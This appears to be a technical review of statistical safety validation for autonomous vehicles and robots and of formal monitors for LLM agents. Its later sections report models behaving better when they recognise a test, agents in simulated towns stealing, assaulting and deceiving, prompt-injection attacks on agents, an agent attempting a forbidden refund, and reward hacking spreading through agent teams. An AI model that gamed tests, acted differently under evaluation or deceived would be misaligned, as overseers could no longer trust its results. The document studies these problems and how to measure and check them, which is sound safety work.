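To show that a system meets a target of one failure in a million trips, engineers need 3 million trips without a failure. If each trip takes a minute to simulate, all of them would take 5.7 years on one computer or about two days on a thousand. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million trips. In practice, engineers would repair the fault, but the repaired program is a different system, so strictly they would have to start counting again.

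The 95% confidence level means that a robot that misses its target would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the robot meets its target.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, applies the same reasoning to test drives. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a vehicle must drive without hazardous behaviour for a distance of −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the accepted risk of passing a vehicle that is too dangerous. With α = 0.05, this is again about 3 divided by the rate. The calculation is valid only if the test routes adequately cover the hazardous situations, including those that nobody has identified. Because fatal accidents are rare, showing that a self-driving car causes no more deaths than human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, according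 to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026).

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a random run satisfies a temporal formula, such as F[0,600] *delivered*. Software simulates *n* runs, checks the formula on each, and reports the fraction that satisfy it. For the estimate to be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough that

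*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. By this bound, an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 simulation runs. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many runs, or about 1.8 million.

The formula for the number of runs does not include the number of states, so the office with three robots, which would have taken an ordinary model checker 266 years, needs no more runs than the office with one, although each run takes longer. However, simulation gives an estimate that may be wrong, whereas a tool such as PRISM calculates the probability from the whole model. Engineers also have to give every choice a probability. For example, they must specify how often a visitor steps into the robot's path, whereas an ordinary model checker can let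 the visitor step anywhere.

The formula gives more runs than necessary for rare failures because it covers the worst case, a probability near one half. It gives 7.4 trillion runs for estimating a failure rate of one in a million to within half its value. If the rate really is that low, about 15 million runs are enough, though that is still a lot for a detailed simulator.

### Making rare failures common

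Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making rare events common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Corso and colleagues recommend it for estimating the probability of rare failures.

Suppose the delivery robot enters the closed corridor only if its camera misses the sign and its map is out of date. Each happens independently on one trip in 1,000, so the robot fails on one trip in a million. The engineers change the simulator so that each happens on half of all trips, and the robot now fails on a quarter of them. Each failure gets a weight, which is its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator:

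(0.001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.001 ÷ 0.5) = 0.000004

In 1,000 altered trips, the engineers should see about 250 failures. Their estimate is then 250 × 0.000004 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 5%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 330 million trips to be as precise.

The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the system has another way to fail that the engineers do not know about. Suppose a software crash also sends the robot into the corridor on one trip in 100,000, and the engineers leave its probability unchanged. The chance that any of the 1,000 altered trips will include the crash is only about 1%. The engineers will probably still report one failure in a million, with the same small margin of error, when the true rate is eleven in a million. A falsification search beforehand can help them learn which events to make more common.

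### Whether scenario tests measure safety

Developers of self-driving cars mostly test chosen scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in, because random driving is uneventful. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this practice leaves four questions unanswered: when to stop testing, how much risk remains, whether the tests improve safety more than ordinary driving would, and how errors in the simulator affect the results.

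Coverage measures which situations the tests have included, not how often the car will fail, so it does not show how much risk remains. The number of faults found does not show this either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers could repair hundreds of these faults and hardly make the system safer.

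They also show that neither kind of testing is always better at finding faults. Suppose a car's only fault makes it fail on 1% of foggy drives, and its developers can afford 1,000 tests. They can either sample ordinary drives at random or divide the tests equally among ten types of scenario, one of which is fog:

| | Fog on 1% of drives | Fog on 50% of drives |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy tests with random drives | about 10 | about 500 |
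| Chance that random drives miss the fault | 90% | 0.7% |
| Foggy tests with ten equal scenario types | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that scenario tests miss the fault | 37% | 37% |

Scenario tests are better when the dangerous situation is rare, and random drives are better when it is common.

The main argument for scenario-based testing is practical. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, rule out proving the safety of highly automated cars by distance driven alone, because it would take too long and cost too much. However, they cite one set of scenarios that still had 120 million test cases after a method for removing unnecessary ones reduced it from 10³¹. They also argue that a simulation need only be "sufficiently valid" for its purpose, since no model is valid in every respect.

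This is a good reason to use scenarios, but it does not show how much risk remains. To estimate that, Zhao and colleagues estimate the failure rate in each type of scenario, multiply it by how often that type occurs, and add up the results. If a car fails on 1% of foggy drives and 0.01% of clear ones, and 1% of drives are foggy, its overall failure rate is about 0.02%. Developers therefore need data on how often each type of scenario occurs, and these frequencies change with new roads and roadworks. The total also leaves out any type of scenario that nobody has listed, however dangerous it is.

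### A hesitating pedestrian, simulated and real

All these calculations describe the simulated car. Fremont and colleagues tested how well such results transfer to a real car. They used their Scenic program in which a pedestrian hesitates in front of a car turning right, and only the pedestrian's timing and stopping point vary.

The team built a simulated copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, from laser scans and photographs. The same open-source driving software, Apollo, controlled the simulated car and the real one. The specification, G(*distance* > 2.5 m), required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so the limit leaves only 0.4 m between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead.

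Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated the specification. The researchers chose seven cases and repeated them on the track with a dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The paper reports that 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. These are percentages of runs (5 of 8 and 14 of 15), not of cases. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24–92% and 68–99.8%. Even these intervals assume that repeated runs of the same case are independent.

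The simulator was useful for choosing tests. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and carrying out about 25 runs took them another half day. If they had picked 23 cases at random, on average fewer than one would have been unsafe in simulation. Two cases chosen using the simulator produced five unsafe runs on the track, including one collision.

The evidence that a "safe" result can be trusted is weaker. If the percentages held for all 1,294 cases, about five in six of the unsafe track runs would come from cases that were safe in simulation, because there are so many more of those cases. The true share is probably lower, since the researchers deliberately included cases close to failure. But in one of those cases, the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation and only 1.94 m away in one track run.

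Replaying the data showed why the car failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

Fremont and colleagues also fed the timings from four track runs back into the simulator. They compared the simulated and real paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths in metres or seconds. If this distance is small enough, a guarantee from simulation carries over to the road with a slightly smaller margin. The paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, which is far too much for a safety margin of 2.5 m. Repeated simulations with identical settings differed from each other by 1 to 4.

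### Missed failures and false alarms

A later experiment compared simulation with reality on a small indoor car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two driving programs. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and the other had separate parts for detecting obstacles with a laser sensor, planning and control. They also tried two intermediate methods. In the first, a real car drove using only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the researchers added virtual objects to the real car's sensor data. These are the numbers of failed runs where the methods disagreed:

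| Program and course | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Separate parts, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the neural network, simulation produced failures near the bend that did not happen in reality, and missed every failure in the unfamiliar room. For the other program, the researchers traced the missed failures to perception. When they gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the car passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality.

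Mixed-reality tests matched the real failure counts each time, but they need a real car on a real floor, so they can't be run 3 million times. The samples are also small, and a toy-sized car indoors doesn't face most of the difficulties of a public road.

Engineers at several companies drew a similar distinction between perception and planning in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). They described simulators that are good enough for testing a planner but not for testing how sensors react to shadows and reflections. Studies often do not examine how a simulator's realism affects test results. The 2026 survey of the reality gap covered 235 studies, of which 132 compared matched simulated and real data. Only 61 reported measures from more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. More realistic camera images do not by themselves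 establish that a test will give the right verdict.

Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether a simulator gives the right failure rate. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the true rates differ by no more than two percentage points. These figures give only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and just passes.

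Two simulators could have the same failure rate for different reasons, so passing the check does not show that the simulated failures are the ones that happen in reality. The check is also nearly useless for very rare failures. If a car fails once in a million scenarios, 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain no failure, and a simulator that can never produce that failure will match them.

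### Three methods that correct each other

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, applied model checking, simulation and physical experiment to a handover task like the one in the table-assembly tests. A robot called BERT 2 holds out an object and lets go when its sensors indicate that the person is ready. When the three methods gave different results, the researchers looked for the cause and corrected whichever model was wrong. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, which they considered suitable for a factory. A looser version, for research, required 60%.

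In the first results, PRISM calculated a success rate of almost exactly 100%, which met the factory requirement. Only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded, mainly because the robot kept dropping the object, which the PRISM model did not account for.

When the real robot then grasped and carried an object 100 times, it dropped the object three times. PRISM's rate of zero was therefore too low, and the simulator's rate of about 20% was too high. In a further experiment with ten volunteers, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded. Two failed because of the grip, seven because the robot did not sense the person pulling, and three because it lost track of where the object was.

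Webster and colleagues gave the simulator more realistic weights, materials and joint limits, and adjusted how hard the simulated person pulled. The success rate rose to 87.8% (439 of 500 runs). One run crashed the robot's control program, a fault that neither of the other methods had revealed.

Correcting the PRISM model was harder. When the researchers entered the measured sensor error rates, it still gave a success rate of almost 100%. The model let each sensor take a new reading again and again until the robot ran out of time, so an error hardly ever mattered. But the measured rates were errors per handover, not per reading. The researchers changed the model so that each sensor reported only once, then added the dropped objects and the crash:

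| Change to the PRISM model | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor reports once | 0.929 × 0.969 | 90.0% |
| The robot drops 2% of objects | × 0.98 | 88.2% |
| The program crashes in 0.2% of runs | × 0.998 | 88.0% |

In all three methods, the robot now met the research requirement and failed the factory one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had fitted both models to the same 100 handovers. A better test would be to predict the success rate for new volunteers. Eight of the original ten worked or studied in robotics, and one person accounted for four of the 12 failures.

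The disagreements support the method more strongly, because they exposed real mistakes, including one in a specification. The robot was also required to hand over the object if the person was ready. This requirement held in all 446 simulated runs where it applied, but in only 88 of 98 real ones. In the simulator's monitor, "ready" meant that the sensors reported the person as ready, so a sensor error could never cause a violation.

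### When a model recognises the test

The neural network on the small car behaved differently in simulation because the images looked different. A language model can also work out that somebody is testing it from clues such as a company with no history or a password that is suspiciously easy to find. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test underestimates the risk.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the cases it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Its failure rate in testing will be 0.1%, a tenth of its rate in use. Running more tests will make the 0.1% estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to 1%. The 3/*n* rule is valid only if the model behaves the same in tests as in real operation, so it does not correct the error.

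In late 2026, Anthropic reported that a new Claude model said more often than Anthropic's other recent models that it suspected it was being tested, and that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of the model very often considered whether it was in an evaluation.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Researchers can check whether its behaviour changes by running the same task with and without the clues that give the test away, much as Ward and colleagues inferred intentions by changing one feature of a situation. If violations increase when the clues are removed, the original test understated them. If nothing changes, the model may be unaffected, or it may have noticed other clues. Sorting runs by whether the model mentions a test is less reliable, because it may recognise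 one without mentioning it. Tasks copied from real use contain fewer clues. Logs from real use contain no clues from a simulation, but researchers can find a failure in them only after it has happened.

### Simulated societies of agents

Some simulations run populations of LLM agents for days. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a virtual town with a library, a police station and a town hall where they could vote on laws. The agents had more than 120 tools, and could die if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software let agents punch each other, steal and burn down buildings.

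The researchers ran five such worlds for 15 days each. In four of them, the same model controlled every agent, and the fifth mixed all four models. Akkil and colleagues give the survivors and the violations in the mixed world, Fortune (2026) gives the number of crimes for Grok, and Gizmodo gives it for Gemini:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
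| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | very few |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |

The study shows that agents in a long simulation can break explicit rules hundreds of times, and that a whole population can die out. One recorded run is enough to show this, just as one trace is enough to refute a safety property. The study also supports the argument in Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, that short benchmarks cannot reveal behaviour that develops over days.

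The experiment does not support a ranking of the models, and Akkil and colleagues say so. They report one representative run per world, having repeated each several times with similar overall results but different numbers. The ten agents in a world talk to and attack each other, so they are not independent samples, and the sample size is the number of worlds. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, seeing no crime in one world rules out only that crime occurs in more than 95% of worlds. Seeing none in five worlds would still allow a rate of 45%. To save money, Akkil and colleagues mostly used cheaper versions of the models, and they did not test the companies' flagship models.

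The results also depend heavily on which rule violations the researchers count. The Claude world had no punches, thefts or arson, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when the records showed it had some. In the mixed world, a language model flagged 28 possible deceptions, but the records confirmed only 12. Some false alarms were agents truthfully reporting other agents' crimes.

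Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adapt to the society around them. In a world of only Grok agents, the agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions, but in a mixed world with other models, the Grok agents' rate was 0.4%. However, the mixed world had only three Grok agents, and agents running the same model could behave very differently. Two of its three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third committed three. Researchers would need to run many mixed worlds to separate the influence of neighbours from chance.

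Press coverage went further than the paper, which disclaims causal conclusions. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers said the models committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. However, the Grok agents were all dead within four days, which left them little time to do so.

Researchers also can't use crime rates in these simulated worlds to estimate how often deployed agents would commit crimes. An agent that treats the town as a game may punch its neighbour without being any more likely to harm a customer, and an agent that suspects a test may behave unusually well. Researchers would have to compare the simulation with logs from real work to find out whether it predicts anything about deployed agents, as Fremont and colleagues did when they compared their simulator's results with track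 tests.

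## Specifying and checking language-model agents

The agents in the simulated town could steal because their rules were only instructions to the model, and the software carried out any action the model output. Developers can also put a program between the model and its tools to enforce formal rules.

Methods for checking BDI programs do not work unchanged on language-model agents, because a language model has no list of goals or plans for AJPF to look up. The model generates plans during the run, partly at random and in response to what its tools return.

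Engineers can still read the tool calls exactly. To open a customer's order, the model must output a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, such as `get_order(8855)`, and ordinary software then runs the tool. A specification can therefore treat the model as a black box and restrict the sequence of calls.

### Two rules and a monitor

Suppose an agent answers customers of an online shop. Let *access* be true when the agent opens an order, and *auth* when software confirms who the customer is. Let *call* be true when the agent uses any tool, and *check* when software checks what the tool returned. (Checks don't count as tool calls.) Here are two rules:

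- **Authentication before access:** (¬*access* U *auth*) ∨ G ¬*access*
- **A check after each tool call:** G(*call* → X *check*)

The first rule needs its second half, G ¬*access*, because U requires authentication to happen eventually. Without that half, an agent that only told a customer the shop's opening hours would violate the rule.

A monitor can run a small automaton for each rule. The access automaton starts in "locked" and moves to "unlocked" at the first authentication. The check automaton starts in "ready", moves to "waiting" after a tool call, and returns to "ready" after a check. The monitor receives each action before it runs:

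| Action the model proposes | Access rule | Check rule | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the order | locked | ready | Block, because nothing has confirmed who the customer is |
| Look up the customer's email address | locked | ready | Allow |
| Check the result, which confirms the customer | locked | waiting | Allow, and unlock access |
| Open the order | unlocked | ready | Allow |
| Cancel the order | unlocked | waiting | Block, because nothing has checked the order details |
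| Check the order details | unlocked | waiting | Allow |
| Cancel the order | unlocked | ready | Allow |
| End the conversation | unlocked | waiting | Allow, although the trace now violates the check rule |

The blocked actions never ran, so they are not part of the trace. The violation occurs because no check followed the last tool call. A monitor can block an action but cannot make the model produce one. Developers can instead have the monitor run the check itself or keep the conversation from ending until the check has run.

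The access rule also has a hole. Once the agent has confirmed one customer's identity, the rule allows it to open anybody's order.

### Checking a workflow before use

In many agent frameworks, developers define the agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the language model, a tool or a human approval, and each edge is a permitted move to another step. The model can choose between edges but cannot add new ones. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from programs in four frameworks and checks it before the agent runs.

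Some checks use only the structure of the graph. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to non-urgent emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Agentproof reports the dead end and prints the path that leads to it. For temporal rules, it explores the graph and the rule's automaton together, much as AJPF does with program states. It follows every edge, so it covers every choice the model could make, but also combinations of choices that the model would never make, which can cause false alarms.

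Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written to include typical mistakes. Five had structural faults, and ten lacked a human approval step that the researchers required. The search also found a violation that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. On an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about a tenth of a second. Because the researchers chose the mistakes, these results do not show how common such faults are in practice.

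A pass guarantees that no path through the graph takes the rule's automaton into its "violated" state, provided that Agentproof has read the graph correctly and the graph does not change while the agent runs. For one framework, the tool identifies human approval by the word "human" in a step's name, so a step called "humanize_text" would presumably count as approval. The guarantee does not cover what the model writes at each step.

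Some of the rules are weaker than the requirements they formalise. Agentproof writes "a human must review each drafted email" as *draft* → F *review*, but the published automaton reaches "violated" only if a second draft comes before the review. It does not reach that state if an agent drafts one email, sends it without review and stops. Another rule, *deploy* → F *approve*, is meant to ensure that someone approves each software release, but it accepts an approval that arrives after the release.

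### Proving a policy program correct

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove properties of a small program that decides which actions to allow. The user states a rule in English, for instance that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. A language model then writes a Python function that takes facts about a proposed action and returns "allow" or "deny". It also writes conditions that the function must meet, in the form of a Hoare triple:

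{precondition} program {postcondition}

A Hoare triple means that if the precondition is true when the program starts, the postcondition is true when it finishes. For the email rule, the postcondition might be that whenever the function returns "allow", every address on the list it received belongs to the company. The system asks the user about ambiguities and tests the function. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove the triple for every possible input. If the proof fails, the language model uses the error message to revise the function.

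When the agent runs, another call to a language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's output. The proof guarantees that the function gives the right answer for the arguments it receives, but not that the postcondition matches what the user meant or that the arguments are correct. If the model leaves one outside address off the list, the function will approve the email, and the proof will still be valid. On a benchmark of web tasks, VeriGuard made the wrong decision in about 3–5% of cases.

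Miculicich and colleagues also tested VeriGuard against attacks that plant malicious instructions in an agent's input or memory. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and with VeriGuard none did. The proof probably does not explain this result. A simpler defence, which used a language model to check whether each action obeyed the rules, also stopped every attack. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the success rate reached zero before they added the proof.

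VeriGuard's advantage over the simpler defence was that agents completed more of their tasks, 63.3% compared with 40.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of this seems to depend on what the system does when it detects a violation. The researchers compared five responses, again using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
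| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent which rule it broke, but block nothing | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Tell the agent and stop the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

Blocking an action without an explanation gave about the same completion rate as the simpler defence.

### Checking a tool call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes before the model finishes writing a tool call. Its rules can refer to the results of earlier calls and to the shop's records, which closes the gap in the access rule. The agent can open an order only if it has already looked up the customer successfully and the order exists and belongs to that customer.

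The system relies on an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. It works like this:

1. It reads the tool call as the model generates it, and looks up any facts that the rule needs, such as who owns the order.
2. It asks the solver whether the trace so far, with this call added, would still satisfy the rules.
3. If not, it discards the offending text and has the model generate a replacement, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.

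With open models, Agent-C can go back to the middle of a call and replace a single argument. It has to regenerate the whole call for closed models, because their providers do not reveal the probability of every possible next word.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. In one case, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account although the original payment was by credit card. The shop's policy forbids this, and the policy was in the model's instructions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund anyway. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. These are the overall results for two models:

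| Model | Rule conformance, alone | Rule conformance, with Agent-C | Task success, alone | Task success, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |

The 100% follows from the design, because a call runs only if the solver accepts it. This guarantees that every call that runs keeps the trace within the written rules, assuming that the rules are right, the shop's records are accurate, and the agent can reach tools only through the checker. The guarantee does not cover what the agent tells the customer. The gain in task success is more informative, because an agent could also have obeyed every rule by doing nothing.

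### Forecasting violations from past runs

Some dangers build up over many steps that are each permitted. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil and then goes to fetch a parcel. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that reacts only at the ten-minute mark is too late if the robot is still at the front door.

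ProbGuard therefore estimates the risk in advance. It describes each moment by yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often past runs moved from one combination of facts to another. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. In past runs, 31 of the 184 transitions from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", so the chain gives this move a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so unseen moves get a small probability instead of zero. Because the chain ignores earlier states, the facts must also record how long the robot has been away.

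The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe from its current state. If this is 0.86 and the developers have set a minimum of 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the language model's prompt, naming the rule and the risky step.

In household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without them. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, driving software that does not use a language model. At a setting that produced no false alarms, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead in the best of seven scenarios. In three others, the warning came less than a second before the violation, and in one of those only a hundredth of a second before.

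The formal guarantee is that, given enough past runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is, with high confidence, within a chosen distance of the true probability. This assumes that the chosen facts determine what is likely to happen next and that future runs resemble past ones. The driving tests used only 30 runs per scenario, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is far too few for the guarantee to apply. Even a perfect forecast does not prevent a violation if the model does not act on the warning.

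### Safe success rate

A verifier that refuses every action is safe but useless, as *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out. The number of blocked actions is therefore a poor measure of an agent's quality. The safe success rate is the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating the specification. An agent that completes 30 of 100 tasks correctly but violates the specification in 20 of those 30 has a success rate of 30% and a safe success rate of 10%.

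Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this on τ-bench with two small open models. In one version of the agent, a second call to the same model compared each proposed action with the policy and could send it back for revision up to three times. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but few tasks ended in safe success:

| Model and tasks | Completed without verifier | Completed safely without verifier | Completed with verifier | Completed safely with verifier |
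|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In many of the violations, the agent relied on information it had made up rather than obtained from the customer or the company's records. A verifier that only reads text has trouble distinguishing made-up information from information the agent obtained from these sources.

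The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the table. With the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B broke a rule in about 97% of the shop tasks it completed. If the verifier had caught each unsafe action with 94% probability, the agent would have needed nearly 60 unsafe attempts per task to break a rule that often, but it had at most 45 attempts (three in each of 15 turns). The verifier must therefore have consistently missed a kind of violation that the researchers found when they audited the runs.

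The models were poor at the tasks, so the safe success rate was close to zero without the verifier, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with it. The "tax" in the paper's title refers to the extra planning and checking, with which agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Rejections usually did not ruin tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. Agents completed 18.7% of the tasks in which the verifier rejected something and no other error occurred, compared with 21.3% of those without any rejection or error.

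Agent-C's results on the same benchmark are much better. Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also complied with the policy, so their task success rate is a safe success rate. With Agent-C, it rose from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, and from 25.5% to 53.3% on the shop tasks for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. Stronger models explain much of the difference between the two studies, but they don't explain why each model improved. Agent-C compares calls with the shop's actual records and gets the model to replace a forbidden call with a permitted one.

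The two studies also use different criteria for violations. Agent-C's access rule requires a successful customer lookup but does not check where the agent got the customer's details, while Sah and colleagues' audit does. The same run could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

Newer agents do better on a similar measure. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) requires an agent to establish every necessary fact before it takes a consequential action. The best of ten combinations of model and software, Claude-5 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 67.2% of cases. The same model succeeded in 63.4% with different software.

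### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of such methods and rated nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Each claim starts at "High" and loses a level for each of these problems found: weak methods, conflicting results, a test setting unlike real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine claims ended at "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the main results for Agentproof, Agent-C, ProbGuard and the verifier on τ-bench, each of which rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting.

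The other two claims reached "Moderate". One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, but the benchmark dates from 2024 and the agents are now old. The other is that language models write LTL with valid syntax more than 90% of the time, but valid syntax does not show that the formulas mean what their authors intended. Even these grades are generous, because GRADE normally starts observational evidence at "Low", and the same deductions from there would put all nine claims at "Very Low".

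The grade applies to measured results such as the 70.6% task success, which could be very different in a hospital. A low grade does not make a proof less valid, so Agent-C will block every call that violates its rules in a hospital, as in a shop, if its assumptions hold there.

Dantas and colleagues word one claim in their review as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but Sah and colleagues' figures show no reduction. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search to test its reliability, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies, along with 11 others that they judged eligible but had not included.

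### Why guarantees for one agent may fail in a group

Of seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only Agentproof addressed several agents working together, and only in part. Checking each agent separately can miss problems in their combined behaviour. Suppose each of a shop's agents may refund up to $100 per order without approval. If two agents each refund $80 for the same order, they refund $160 in total, but neither agent's monitor reports a violation. To catch this, a monitor needs the combined trace of both agents and a rule limiting the total refund per order.

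A guarantee about a group may also assume behaviour that its members do not show. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two language models bid in an auction where the best strategy for every bidder is provably to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other usually bid close to its true value, but bid it exactly in only 3.3% of trials.

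Agents also change their behaviour in response to each other. The proof about the two rescue robots needed an assumption about the radio link between them, because each robot had been checked alone. In a group of LLM agents, each agent reads text the others wrote, and tests of a single agent may never include such text.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed some tests, but one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to report a task that they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. These results, from several experiments, are for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna:

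| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team whose shared record contained only honest work | 4% |
| In a team whose record contained a cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

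In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated, and every agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The comparison between 44% and 2% does not by itself prove that neighbours caused the cheating, because Vaid did not choose at random which other agents would cheat. The experiments with shared records are better evidence, because the agents had the same task and only the contents of the record changed.

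The size of the effect varies greatly. When the networks worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Some of the cheating did not depend on teammates, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid told them the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

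The fourth row of the table matters most for runtime monitors. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, which would be excellent for a monitor of a single agent. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and a third of the agents that could read it went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them spreading.
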